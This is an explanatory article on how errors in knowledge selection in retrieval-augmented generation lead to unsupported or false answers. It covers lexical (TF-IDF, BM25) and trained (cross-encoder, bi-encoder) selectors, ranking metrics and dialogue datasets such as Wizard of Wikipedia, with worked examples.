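# How Errors in Knowledge Selection Lead to Hallucination in Knowledge-Grounded Text Generation

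## Knowledge-grounded generation and the place of selection in it

In knowledge-grounded text generation, a language model answers a question using text supplied with the question, instead of relying only on what it learned in training. Most researchers now call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) gives three reasons for building systems this way: language models often get facts wrong when they answer from memory, they have no access to private documents such as company records, and their knowledge stops at the date of their training. Supplying text helps with all three problems if the system selects the right text.

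Some component has to choose the model's source text from a collection that may hold millions of passages. Each candidate sentence, snippet or passage is a knowledge item. The question, or the conversation so far, is the context. Knowledge selection is the whole process of choosing which items reach the model that writes the answer. When selection misses the item containing the needed fact, the model usually answers anyway, and part of its answer may have no basis in the supplied text.

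### One turn through the pipeline

*uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Lupart, Mekonnen and colleagues, 2026) uses a short conversation about Apple to explain a system entered in a competition on multi-turn question answering. A user asks who the company's chief executive is, the system replies, and the user then types "its address?"

The context is the whole conversation. "Its address?" is useless as a search query on its own, so a language model first rewrites it as a full question about the address of Apple Inc. The retriever searches the full collection with this question and returns 1,000 passages. A reranker then scores each passage against the question and keeps the best 20. A second reranker, the language model GPT-4.1, compares these 20 with one another, using the whole conversation, and returns ten of them in a new order. The generator, also GPT-4.1, receives the top five and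 the conversation and writes the response. Many systems have only one reranker, or none. Methods that need more computation per passage come later because they are practical only on a short list.

Every list in this chain is a subset of the list before it. Li and Ouyang (2024), in *How Does Knowledge Selection Help Retrieval Augmented Generation?*, write K for the retrieved set and K′ for the passages left after reranking or filtering, with K′ ⊆ K. A passage that the retriever ranks 1,001st therefore never reaches the first reranker, however well it answers the question. Losses also compound across stages. Suppose the retriever finds the needed passage for 80 questions out of 100 and the reranker keeps it in 90% of those cases, so the generator sees it for 72 questions. A perfect reranker could only raise that number to 80.

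Li and Ouyang conclude that only the retriever can raise recall, the share of needed items that the system finds, while a later selector can remove irrelevant items but will probably lose some needed ones. This holds when recall is measured over the whole set of items. If the generator reads only the top five passages, a reranker can still help a great deal by moving the needed passage from rank 300 to rank 3.

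Lupart and colleagues point out that rewriting the question compresses the conversation and may drop a condition that the user set in an earlier turn. Their second reranker therefore takes the full conversation as input, but it can rerank only the 20 passages that the rewritten question retrieved.

The generator cannot recover a lost passage either. It can supply the missing fact from its own parameters, the numerical weights in which training has stored a good deal of factual knowledge. The fact will sometimes be right, but the remaining passages cannot show whether the generator recalled it correctly or invented it.

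*SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) describes how the language model in many current assistants calls the retriever as a tool, chooses its own queries and may search again when the first results fall short. A second search can recover an item the first one missed, but each search returns only a small part of a collection, and the model still writes from the results.

### Support, truth and chitchat

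Researchers do not agree on the meaning of "hallucination". According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), early work on language generation used the word for text that was unfaithful to a given source, and later work extended it to false statements about the world. Jurafsky and Martin define it in the later sense. The older sense is more useful for studying selection, so "hallucination" here means unsupported content: statements in the response that neither the selected items nor the context support, whether or not they are true. A factual error is a false statement about the world.

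Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, propose that a source P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s". The annotator must first spell out what the statement means in the context of the conversation. In one of their examples, the response "he was 25 years old" becomes the claim that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A passage that gives his birth date as February 1943 and the release date as November 1968 supports this claim without stating his age, so support allows for some reasoning. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the truth of the source to other measures.

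The Apple question shows the difference between support and truth. Apple moved its headquarters from 1 Infinite Loop to Apple Park in 2017. Suppose the selected passage gives the new address, and the generator adds that the main building is shaped like a ring. The addition is true, but nothing in the passage supports it. Now suppose the collection also holds a page from 2010, and the reranker keeps the old page and drops the new one. The generator answers "1 Infinite Loop", which the selected page fully supports but which is false. The error lies entirely in the selection, since the generator reported the page accurately.

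Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the two criteria into formal terms. Let R be the reference text, and let R ⊨ c mean that R gives sufficient evidence for the claim c. Then, for an answer a:

- y_faith(a, R) = 1 if a contains at least one claim c for which R ⊨ c does not hold;
- y_fact(a, R) = 1 if a contains at least one claim that contradicts R, or at least one specific factual claim that is false.

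A value of 1 marks a hallucination under that criterion. In their setting, R is the answer key of a question-answering dataset, and the criteria disagree only when a correct answer adds something true that the key does not mention, like the ring-shaped building. If R is instead whatever a selector picked, the criteria can also disagree when an answer is faithful to R but false, as with the Infinite Loop answer (y_faith = 0, y_fact = 1).

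The choice of criterion changes the numbers researchers report. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers for factual correctness and asked language models to judge the same answers. For most combinations of judge and answering model, the judge agreed more closely with the human labels when instructed to assess correctness instead of faithfulness to the reference.

For the competition system, Lupart and colleagues compared retrieval quality with three scores for the finished response. The two scores that measure the response against a reference answer rose with retrieval quality (correlations of 0.48 and 0.41), but faithfulness to the supplied passages did not (0.08). They expected this, since a response can follow poor passages as closely as good ones. A faithfulness score alone will therefore miss selection errors like the Infinite Loop one.

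Conversation also contains replies that need no checking. *DialFact* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a user who has family in Ireland and asks whether the other speaker has been there. The evidence is a sentence that places Ireland in the North Atlantic. It supports a reply that puts the island there and contradicts one that puts it in the North Pacific. A reply that calls Ireland the most popular tourist location in Europe goes beyond the evidence. "I haven't been but want to!" is a chitchat response, which contains no fact that anyone could look up.

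The line between chitchat and checkable claims is not sharp. When DialFact's annotators decided which replies were checkable, their agreement was only 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). One difficult reply called Guns N' Roses the greatest rock band of all time. *Rome was built in 1776* (Santhanam, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2021) also counts personal information as chitchat. Its examples include a machine-written reply whose speaker claims to live in the Arctic, which is untrue of any language model but can't be checked in an encyclopedia.

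Chitchat is common enough to affect measured hallucination rates. Santhanam and colleagues generated 3,600 responses, giving the model a knowledge item each time, and found that 33% of the responses that suited the conversation were not checkable. If 100 responses include 33 of chitchat and 20 with unsupported content, the hallucination rate is 20% of all responses but about 30% of those that make a checkable claim, so a system could lower the first rate by producing more chitchat.

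### Wizard of Wikipedia

Much of the early evidence on selection comes from one dataset, *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018). It contains 22,311 dialogues in which pairs of crowdworkers chatted about one of 1,365 topics, such as Gouda cheese or Arnold Schwarzenegger. One worker played the apprentice, a curious learner who saw no reference material, and the other played the wizard. Before each reply, the wizard saw passages from Wikipedia and clicked on the one sentence most relevant to the planned reply, or on "no sentence used", which happened in 6.2% of turns. Wizards had instructions to work the knowledge into a natural reply and not to recite it.

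The dataset stores the clicked sentence as the gold item for that turn, in a field named "checked_sentence" on ParlAI's *Wizard of Wikipedia* page. Researchers can later put a model in the wizard's place and test whether it picks the same sentence. Each turn can have only one gold sentence, even where others would have worked as well.

The candidate sentences came from a TF-IDF search, which ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The search returned the opening paragraphs of the seven best-matching articles for the last two turns, and the wizard also saw the first ten sentences of the article on the original topic. That made about 61 candidates per turn, out of some 93 million sentences in the collection. Dinan and colleagues had to fix the search in advance because the wizards needed to see its results, so a sentence the search missed could never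 become gold, even if the wizard would have preferred it. A model that chooses among the 61 candidates is reranking them, and its score doesn't measure how well it would search all of Wikipedia.

In one conversation, the apprentice asks whether armadillos are native to a Spanish-speaking part of the world. The candidates include a sentence on the Spanish meaning of "armadillo", one that classes armadillos as New World mammals, and one on the range of the nine-banded armadillo. The wizard answers that armadillos live mostly in North, Central and South America, closely following the wording of the third sentence. But that sentence covers only one species and the reply covers all armadillos, so even this human reply would fail the "According to P" test if the third sentence were the only source.

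The machine-written replies contain a worse case of the same mistake. In a chat about Granny Smith apples, one of Dinan and colleagues' models wrote that they had been "grown for thousands of years in asia and europe". The researchers marked this as a clear factual mistake; the variety dates from nineteenth-century Australia. The statement is true of apples in general, so the model had probably selected a sentence about apples, although the published transcript does not include it. If so, annotators could classify the same selection error differently. One who reads "they" loosely will judge the reply supported but false, while one who reads it as "Granny Smith apples" will judge it both unsupported and false.

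### Scoring a ranked list

Three measures of selection recur in this research. Recall@k is the share of all gold items that appear among the top k. Precision@k is the share of the top k that are gold. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first gold item, and the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of this value over many contexts. A context counts as zero if the system finds no gold item.

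Suppose a selector returns this list for the armadillo question. Three items in the collection would answer the question, and the list includes two of them but omits the third, a sentence on the range of the giant armadillo.

| Rank | Knowledge item | Answers the question? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spanish meaning of the word "armadillo" | No |
| 2 | Range of the nine-banded armadillo | Yes |
| 3 | Leathery shell of the armadillo | No |
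| 4 | Armadillos as New World mammals | Yes |
| 5 | Armadillos in zoos | No |

Recall@5 is 2/3, or about 0.67, and precision@5 is 2/5, or 0.4. The first useful item is at rank 2, so the reciprocal rank is 1/2. If a second context had its first useful item at rank 1, the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) over both would be (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. The item at rank 1 is a distractor because it shares the word "Spanish" with the question but does not contain the needed fact.

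The same list scores differently with a single gold label, as in Wizard of Wikipedia. If only the sentence on the nine-banded armadillo counts as correct, recall@5 rises to 1 and precision@5 falls to 0.2, the highest value possible with one correct sentence among five. Recall@1 is 0 in both cases.

Recall@k can only rise or stay level as k grows, so a recall figure means very little without its k. The k that matters most for the risk of hallucination is the number of items the generator reads. In the Apple system that is five, while the retriever's ceiling is its recall@1000. MRR ignores everything after the first gold item, so it suits questions that one passage can answer but is poorly suited to those that need two. It has long been used in question answering. The organisers of TREC's *Question Answering Track*, part of a US government-sponsored series of retrieval evaluations, used it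 to score ranked lists of up to five responses to each of 200 factual questions. *Comprehensive Comparison of RAG Methods Across Multi-Domain Conversational QA* (2026) still reports MRR over the top five. Across its eight datasets, plain retrieval without a reranker scored from 8 to 92 out of 100.

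## Selection by word overlap: TF-IDF and BM25

A lexical selector scores each knowledge item by the words it shares with the context. It uses only word counts, so it requires no training on examples of good and bad selections. The two standard methods are TF-IDF, which produced the candidate sentences for Wizard of Wikipedia, and BM25, a refinement that Stephen Robertson and colleagues developed in the 1990s.

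### The formulas

TF-IDF stands for "term frequency times inverse document frequency". The weight of a word t in a text d is

w(t, d) = tf(t, d) × log(N / df(t))

where tf(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in d, N is the number of texts in the collection, and df(t) is the number of texts that contain t. A word that occurs in every text has a weight of zero, because log 1 = 0. Rarity depends on the collection: "armadillo" is a rare word in an encyclopedia and a common one in a book about armadillos.

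With these weights, every text becomes a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each word in the vocabulary. Cosine similarity then compares the context q with a knowledge item d:

cos(q, d) = Σ w(t, q) × w(t, d) / (√Σ w(t, q)² × √Σ w(t, d)²)

Each sum runs over the whole vocabulary, but only shared words add to the numerator. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two vectors, so long texts don't score higher merely because they contain more words. The result is 0 if the texts share no word with a nonzero weight and 1 if they contain the same words in the same proportions.

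BM25 changes the way repetition and length count:

BM25(q, d) = Σ idf(t) × tf(t, d) × (k₁ + 1) / (tf(t, d) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / avgdl))

idf(t) = ln(1 + (N − df(t) + 0.5) / (df(t) + 0.5))

This sum runs over the words of the query, and most implementations count a repeated query word each time. The length |d| is the number of words in d, and avgdl is the average number of words per text in the collection. The developer sets the two constants, often to k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75. The constant k₁ limits the reward for repetition. However often a word occurs in d, its idf is multiplied by less than k₁ + 1. The constant b sets the penalty for length, from none at 0 to full at 1. A BM25 score has no fixed maximum, so a score of 7 may be high for one query and low for another.

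### Three sentences scored by hand

Suppose a user asks, "Are armadillos from a Spanish-speaking country?" The collection holds 1,000 sentences about animals, including these three:

- A: "Armadillo" is a Spanish word.
- B: Armadillos live in Mexico.
- C: The giant armadillo is the largest armadillo.

Only B helps answer the question. The selector first drops function words such as "the" and "in", turns plurals into singulars and splits the hyphenated word. The question becomes "armadillo, Spanish, speaking, country".

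Suppose that "armadillo", "country", "word", "live" and "largest" each occur in 100 of the 1,000 sentences, and "Spanish", "speaking", "Mexico" and "giant" in 10 each. With logarithms to base 10, one occurrence of a word in the first group weighs 1 and one in the second group weighs 2. The vectors are:

- Question: armadillo 1, Spanish 2, speaking 2, country 1; length √10 ≈ 3.16
- A: armadillo 1, Spanish 2, word 1; length √6 ≈ 2.45
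- B: armadillo 1, live 1, Mexico 2; length √6 ≈ 2.45
- C: armadillo 2, giant 2, largest 1; length √9 = 3

The cosine for A is (1 × 1 + 2 × 2) / (3.16 × 2.45) ≈ 0.65. B shares only "armadillo" with the question and gets 1 / (3.16 × 2.45) ≈ 0.13. C has "armadillo" twice and gets 2 / (3.16 × 3) ≈ 0.21.

BM25 gives "armadillo" an idf of 2.30 and "Spanish" an idf of 4.56. If the average sentence has four words after function words are removed, BM25 multiplies a word's idf by 2.2 / 1.975 ≈ 1.11 when the word occurs once in a three-word sentence, and by 4.4 / 3.2 ≈ 1.38 when it occurs twice in a four-word sentence.

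| Sentence | Shared words | Cosine | BM25 | Answers the question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | armadillo, Spanish | 0.65 | 7.64 | No |
| C | armadillo (twice) | 0.21 | 3.16 | No |
| B | armadillo | 0.13 | 2.56 | Yes |

Both methods rank the useful sentence last. A ranks first because it contains "Spanish", although it is about a word and the question is about a place. C ranks above B only because it repeats "armadillo". BM25 reduces C's advantage from about 60% to about 23%.

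### A working selector with a threshold

Hedayatnia, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Policy-Driven Neural Response Generation for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Systems*, built a selector of this kind for social conversation. It runs before each reply:

1. Turn the other speaker's last turn into a TF-IDF vector.
2. Compute its cosine similarity with every sentence in the knowledge collection.
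3. Take the sentence with the highest score.
4. If the score is above 0.2, pass the sentence to the generator. Otherwise, use no knowledge.

The researchers set the threshold of 0.2 by hand. They also mention BM25 as their ranking model, but their equation is for cosine similarity, and 0.2 is a sensible threshold only for cosine similarity. All the BM25 scores in the table would pass it.

A threshold is useful in chat because many turns need no facts. But a low score can also mean that the needed fact is present but worded differently. In the armadillo example, A passes easily. If the collection lacked A, the selector would pass C, at 0.21, and reject B, at 0.13, even though B is the sentence that helps. If the collection lacked both A and C, the generator would receive nothing and would have to answer a factual question from its own parameters.

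In *Call for Customized Conversation*, Jang, Lim and colleagues (2021) used TF-IDF to select knowledge for conversations about landmarks, choosing it over a trained retriever for its speed. Their selector compares the user's last question with the paragraphs of the landmark's Wikipedia page and always keeps the best five, with no minimum score. The top paragraph was about 83% similar in meaning to the gold knowledge. Since every candidate came from the page on the right landmark, that figure is weak evidence of how often the paragraph contained the needed fact.

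### The last turn or the whole conversation

Both selectors ignore everything before the last turn. Adding earlier turns to the query can supply a missing name, but a lexical selector gives a word from ten turns ago the same weight as a new one, and the words that recur most are usually the names of the topic.

*MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of query on 110 human-written conversations. Queries containing the full conversation, or even a few turns of it, consistently did worse than the last user turn alone. Long queries often returned the same passages repeatedly, although each conversation needed 16.9 different passages on average. The problem is likely to be worse when the topic changes. One dataset in *Comprehensive Comparison of RAG Methods Across Multi-Domain Conversational QA* switches topic every three or four questions, so a query built from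 the whole conversation soon fills with names from earlier topics.

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, measured how including earlier turns in the query affects BM25. They split 750 questions into clues, which a simulated user revealed one per turn, and BM25 retrieved five passages at each turn. Across all turns, BM25 retrieved 51.7% of the needed passages when each query contained only the latest clue, and 35.3% when it contained every clue so far. Of the seven retrieval methods tested, only BM25 led to better answers with the latest turn than with the full history.

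Li, Ai and colleagues (2025), in *LexRAG*, found the opposite for legal advice. They tested BM25 on 1,013 Chinese legal consultations, and recall@10 rose from 18.75% when the query was the last question to 21.28% when it was the full conversation. They suggest that the added context clarifies what the pronouns refer to. But a query made of all the user's questions, without the replies, reached only 17.86%, although those questions also contain many of the missing nouns. The gain probably came largely from the replies, which legal experts had written in the vocabulary of the statutes.

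### Training labels taken from the reply

Hedayatnia and colleagues worked with Topical-Chat, a collection of about 11,000 conversations first released in 2019. Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2023), in *Topical-Chat*, describe how pairs of crowdworkers chatted about news articles, Wikipedia introductions and fun facts from Reddit. After each turn, the workers marked the section they had used, but not the sentence. To train a generator on single sentences, the researchers had to guess which sentence lay behind each reply. They chose

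k̂ = argmax over kᵢ of cos(x, kᵢ)

where the kᵢ are the sentences in the speaker's reading material and x is the TF-IDF vector of the reply that the human went on to write. "Argmax" means that k̂ is the sentence with the highest score. The IDF counts come from the reading material, with each sentence treated as a separate document.

At run time there is no reply to compare with, so the system has to search with the context, which can give very different results from searching with the reply. In an example from Hedayatnia and colleagues, one speaker says they would hate a cold bench and wouldn't want to watch football somewhere that cold. A possible reply, "I heard NFL has no official rule against female players", closely matches a sentence in the knowledge collection. The speaker's turn shares no content word with that sentence, so the run-time selector would give the sentence a score of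 zero.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues call selecting knowledge without seeing the human reply an open problem, and their test results do not measure it. Supplying the sentence most similar to the human reply raised the word overlap between the machine's reply and the human's (unigram F1) from 0.16 to 0.22 on familiar topics. Part of that gain comes from using the human reply to choose the sentence. Hedayatnia and colleagues' simplest generator scored about 0.25 with sentences matched to the reply and 0.18 with sentences selected using the dialogue context. Some of the lost overlap may be harmless, because a different sentence can still lead to a good reply.

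The labels are also uncertain. The original formula has no threshold, so it assigns a knowledge sentence even to pure chitchat. Hedayatnia and colleagues later applied their cut-off of 0.2 to the labels too. Annotators gave the human replies an average of 1.92 out of 3 for how well they used the matched sentence, so either the match was sometimes wrong or the speaker had used only part of the sentence.

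According to *Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9* (2022), the organisers of a dialogue competition later used the original study's heuristic to give entrants the best fact for each context. Entrants who used that fact did not have to select one themselves.

### Where word overlap fails

TF-IDF and BM25 can miss a relevant item that uses different words from the query. An item that shares no word with the query scores zero, and retrieving more results will not recover it. Li and colleagues give the example of a user whose girlfriend was already pregnant when they got together and who asks whether the child can join the household register. A lawyer would search for "child out of wedlock" and "birth certificate", but neither term appears in the question.

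BM25's recall can depend heavily on how the query is worded. In *GreekBarRetrieval* (2026), a test of search in Greek statutes, a language model's rewrites of the queries raised BM25's recall@100 from 0.36 to 0.60. When the model could read the results and search again, recall reached 0.67. The statutes did not change, so BM25 had been missing many articles only because of the query's wording. Handa and Azad reworded full questions as conversational clues and submitted all the clues together. The clues kept the original names and relations, but BM25's recall@5 fell from 45.6% to 18.6%.

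IDF gives rare words more weight, and the name of a topic is often the rarest word in a question. Someone who asks how long armadillos sleep needs a sentence about sleep, but "armadillo" may outweigh "sleep" so heavily that any sentence about armadillos ranks above one about the sleep of burrowing mammals. Reducing a query to keywords can make this worse. *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) reports that keyword lists and similar rewrites consistently hurt retrieval because they distorted the user's intent and gave rare terms too much weight. Adding a plain conversational rewrite to the user's last turn helped.

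A selector that drops function words loses the pronoun in "its address?" and searches only for "address", which matches pages about any company. In Katsis and colleagues' test, rewriting the last turn as a complete question raised BM25's recall@5 from 0.20 to 0.25. Only about 1.3 questions per conversation refer back this way, so the average gain probably understates the benefit for those questions.

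The sentence most similar to a statement often just repeats it. *Multi-Sentence Knowledge Selection in Open-Domain Dialogue* (Eric, Chartier and colleagues, 2022) gives an example about the band Nickelback. One speaker asks for an opinion, and the other replies that Nickelback is a Canadian rock band, formed in 1995, that is not very good. The top TF-IDF result states that Nickelback is a Canadian rock band formed in 1995 in Hanna, Alberta, which adds only the town. A trained ranker put a sentence about the band's members first.

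A similarity threshold cannot catch this error, because a near-copy of the user's message passes it more easily than any other sentence. People also select repetitive sentences. In another of Eric and colleagues' examples, a user explains that kale is a leaf cabbage, and the gold sentence chosen by a human leads the generator to reply that kale "is actually a leaf cabbage". The selected sentence supports this reply well, but the reply is useless to the user.

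### Paraphrase and changing evidence

Word overlap depends on exact wording, so two people who ask the same question in different words may receive answers based on different evidence. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested this with BM25 and a Wikipedia collection. It used a paraphrasing model to produce ten versions of each prompt and recorded whether any version changed the retrieved document.

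They then grouped the prompts by the stability of the answers. On Wiki-FACTOR, where a model must choose the true continuation of a Wikipedia passage, the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct were:

| Answers across paraphrases | Prompts with a change in the retrieved document |
|---|---|
| Consistently correct | 27% |
| Consistently wrong | 45% |
| Inconsistent | 73% |

On FEVER, a set of claims to judge true or false, the figures were between 88% and 93% in all three groups.

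One prompt concerns a bar owner named Tarracino. Without retrieval, the model usually chose the false statement that Tarracino retired in 1992. BM25 found a document with the correct year, 1989, for some paraphrases of the prompt but not others, and the model gave the correct answer only when it received that document. With retrieval, the chance that two random paraphrases would lead to the same answer fell from 0.82 to 0.45.

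These figures probably overstate the practical problem. A single change among ten paraphrases is enough to count, and a different document may contain the same fact. Ganesh and colleagues did not check that the paraphrases kept their meaning, so some changes in retrieval may have been appropriate. They also tested no other retriever, so it is unclear whether trained models are steadier. Retrieval still increased the number of questions in the consistently correct group.

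### Why systems still use it

Exact matching helps when a query contains a specific term, such as an error code, a surname or a statute number. These terms occur in few texts, so they get a high weight, and each matches only itself. A search for "2017" will not return a page about 2016 merely because the two years appear in similar sentences.

Lexical selection also needs no labelled examples, so it works on a new subject as soon as someone adds the texts. The word counts need to be current, though. Eric and colleagues found that TF-IDF did somewhat worse on topics missing from the training set, which they attributed partly to IDF weights computed from that set.

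Selection by word overlap takes little computation because the system stores an inverted index, which lists the texts containing each word. To answer a query, the system looks up only the lists for the query's words. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, compared BM25 with other methods on the documents of a fictional company, using the same language model to write every answer. With 1,144 documents, a software agent that opened files one after another scored 77.4 out of 100 and BM25 scored 74.7, but the agent used 39 times as many tokens (word pieces read or written by the model) per question. With all 511,959 documents, BM25 scored 50.5, the agent 30.7, and a system with a small trained retriever 29.9.

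That lead may not carry over to other collections. The benchmark's creators generated some of the questions from the documents, and such questions tend to reuse the documents' wording. But Wang and colleagues used BM25 to find many of the misleading documents they planted, which should have made the test harder for BM25.

Finally, a developer can break a lexical score down by word. In the armadillo example, sentence A gets 2.56 of its 7.64 points from "armadillo" and 5.08 from "Spanish", so the developer can see that "Spanish" caused the error. Lowering the weight of "Spanish" would reduce A's score, but sentence B would still get no points for "Mexico", because neither formula connects Mexico with a Spanish-speaking country.

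## Selection by trained models, and how much recall it gains

A trained selector learns from contexts paired with knowledge items that people marked as relevant. From these examples, it can learn that "Mexico" helps to answer a question about Spanish-speaking countries. Trained selectors have usually started from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or one of its successors. BERT converts each token in a text into a vector that depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets a different vector in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans.

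### The cross-encoder

A cross-encoder reads the context together with one knowledge item and outputs a relevance score for the pair. Kim, Eric and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Domain APIs*, trained one for a travel-booking assistant that answers questions from FAQ pages. In one of their conversations, a user who is booking a train mentions a dog and asks whether the trains allow pets. For each FAQ entry, the system takes these steps:

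1. Join the conversation and the FAQ entry into one text, with a special marker at the start.
2. Run BERT on this text. Each of BERT's layers updates the vector of every token using the vectors of all the others, so the vector for "pets" in the FAQ entry comes to reflect the word "dog" in the conversation.
3. Pass the final vector of the marker through one added layer, which turns it into a number s between 0 and 1. This is the estimated probability that the entry is relevant.

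The added layer starts with random weights, so at first s means nothing. Training adjusts this layer and BERT itself to reduce the binary cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σ ln(sᵢ) − Σ ln(1 − sⱼ)

The first sum runs over the relevant entries i and the second over the irrelevant entries j. Suppose the model gives 0.8 to the only relevant entry and 0.3 and 0.1 to two irrelevant ones. The loss is −ln 0.8 − ln 0.7 − ln 0.9 ≈ 0.22 + 0.36 + 0.11 = 0.69. It would be zero if the model gave 1 to the relevant entry and 0 to the others.

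Annotators usually mark only the relevant items, so researchers have to find irrelevant ones, called negatives, themselves. Kim and colleagues drew negatives at random from the other FAQ entries about the same hotel or restaurant. For general questions, they used other entries about the same service, such as trains. An entry about the same hotel is harder to reject than one about a different hotel, so the model has to learn to tell a question about pets from one about parking. The researchers tried 1, 5, 9 and 13 negatives for each relevant entry, and 5 worked best.

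At run time, the cross-encoder scores every candidate and the system sorts them by score. The collection has about 18 entries per hotel, so a question about one hotel takes about 18 runs of BERT.

### The bi-encoder

That approach is far too slow for a large collection. MS MARCO, a dataset of questions that people typed into Bing, has 8.8 million passages. A cross-encoder that scored 1,000 passages a second would need almost two and a half hours for each question. The system can't compute the scores in advance either, because every score depends on the question.

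A bi-encoder encodes the question and the passage separately and compares the two vectors, which researchers call embeddings. Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *RocketQA*, use the dot product as the score:

sim(q, p) = E_q(q) · E_p(p)

Here E_q(q) is the vector of the question and E_p(p) is the vector of the passage. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The system computes all the passage vectors once and stores them. For each new question, it runs the model once and finds the passages with the highest dot products, which takes much less computation than running BERT on each passage.

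Training uses a contrastive loss, which compares the relevant passage p⁺ with a set of negatives p⁻:

L = −ln [ e^sim(q, p⁺) / (e^sim(q, p⁺) + Σ e^sim(q, p⁻)) ]

If the relevant passage has a similarity of 5 and two negatives have 3 and 2, the fraction is about 148 / (148 + 20 + 7) ≈ 0.84, and the loss is 0.17. Adding the same amount to all three similarities would leave the loss unchanged, so the model learns only to score the relevant passage above the others.

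The negatives can come from the same training batch with almost no extra computation. Each question in the batch has its own relevant passage, and the passages of the other questions serve as its negatives. Qu and colleagues pooled these passages across eight processors with 512 questions each, which gave every question 4,095 negatives. The mean reciprocal rank over the top ten passages (MRR@10) rose from 32.4 to 33.3 out of 100.

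A bi-encoder computes a passage's vector before the question is known, so it must use the same vector for every question. A cross-encoder compares the words of the question with those of the passage and is usually more accurate. Many systems therefore use a bi-encoder or BM25 as the retriever and a cross-encoder as the reranker.

The choice of retriever then sets the upper limit on recall. Qu and colleagues report the share of questions for which at least one retrieved passage contains an answer, using Natural Questions, a set of questions from Google's search logs.

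| Retriever | MS MARCO, top 50 | MS MARCO, top 1,000 | Natural Questions, top 20 | Natural Questions, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 59.2% | 85.7% | 59.1% | 73.7% |
| RocketQA (bi-encoder) | 85.5% | 97.9% | 82.7% | 88.5% |

When a reranker receives 1,000 MS MARCO passages from BM25, the relevant passage is missing for 14.3% of the questions, so the reranker cannot select it. With the bi-encoder, that share is 2.1%. But the bi-encoder had a large advantage because it was trained on about 500,000 questions from the same source as the test questions. It also needs more upkeep. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) points out that vector search depends on the quality of the embedding model and adds indexing delays that lexical search avoids.

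### Relevant items used as negatives

Most random negatives are too easy. For a question about armadillos, a model learns very little from a passage on tax law. Researchers therefore add hard negatives, passages that a retriever ranks highly but that are not labeled relevant.

Many of these passages are relevant. Annotators marked an average of only 1.1 passages as relevant to each MS MARCO question, out of 8.8 million. Qu and colleagues examined the top unlabelled passages for 100 questions and found that about 70% answered the question or were highly relevant to it. For example, when the question is how many kilohertz there are in a megahertz, the labelled passage gives the answer as 1,000. An unlabelled passage, ranked second, explains both prefixes and shows that 0.005 megahertz is 5 kilohertz. If that passage is used as a negative, the model learns to give a good answer a low score.

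Such mistakes do a lot of damage under a binary loss. If a model gives a relevant passage a score of 0.95 but the training data marks it as irrelevant, the loss for that passage is −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0. A true negative with a score of 0.05 adds only about 0.05, so the false label contributes almost 60 times as much. Its share of the loss grows as the model gets better at recognising relevant passages. Contrastive loss has the same weakness, because the negatives with the highest similarity dominate the sum.

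For the bi-encoder on MS MARCO, the effect was large:

| Training negatives | MRR@10 |
|---|---|
| Passages of other questions only | 33.3 |
| With unfiltered hard negatives | 26.0 |
| With filtered hard negatives | 36.4 |

Qu and colleagues trained a cross-encoder to filter the hard negatives and kept only the passages it scored below 0.1. They then used the cross-encoder to label passages for up to 1.7 million additional questions, which raised MRR@10 to 37.0.

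These results are from 2020, and filtering has since become a standard technique. The survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) also describes a simpler method, SimANS, which picks negatives ranked close to the relevant passage and avoids both the easiest and the most similar ones. The 70% figure applies to MS MARCO, where annotators looked at only a few passages per question. It should be much lower in a collection such as a hotel's FAQ page, where two entries rarely answer the same question.

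### Four selectors on the same FAQ entries

Kim and colleagues compared lexical and trained selection on that kind of collection. They started from MultiWOZ, a set of written conversations about travel in and around Cambridge, England. Crowdworkers added 9,072 questions that the booking database could not answer, such as whether a hotel accepts dogs, and wrote replies based on 938 FAQ entries. The test set has 980 of these questions.

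All four selectors chose from the same candidates, which were either the entries about the right hotel or restaurant or the general entries about the right service. TF-IDF and BM25 used the conversation as the query. The third selector used an untrained BERT encoder, meaning one with general language training but no training in selection. It converted the conversation and the entry into separate vectors and compared them by cosine similarity. The fourth selector was the trained cross-encoder.

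| Selector | Recall@1 | Recall@5 | MRR@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 51.1% | 80.7% | 0.618 |
| BM25 | 49.8% | 82.7% | 0.611 |
| BERT encoder, untrained | 12.8% | 42.8% | 0.226 |
| BERT cross-encoder, trained | 83.4% | 97.6% | 0.891 |

TF-IDF ranked the right entry first for about 501 of the 980 questions, and the trained cross-encoder did so for about 817. If the generator uses only the top entry, replacing TF-IDF with the cross-encoder cuts the share of questions with the wrong evidence from 49% to 17%.

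The comparison is clean because usually only one entry is right. A hotel's FAQ page has one entry on pets and one on parking, so a selector that picks a different entry than the annotators did has almost certainly made a mistake. In a few cases more than one entry is right, as when a user asks whether either of two hotels would accept a dog and the answer needs an entry from each.

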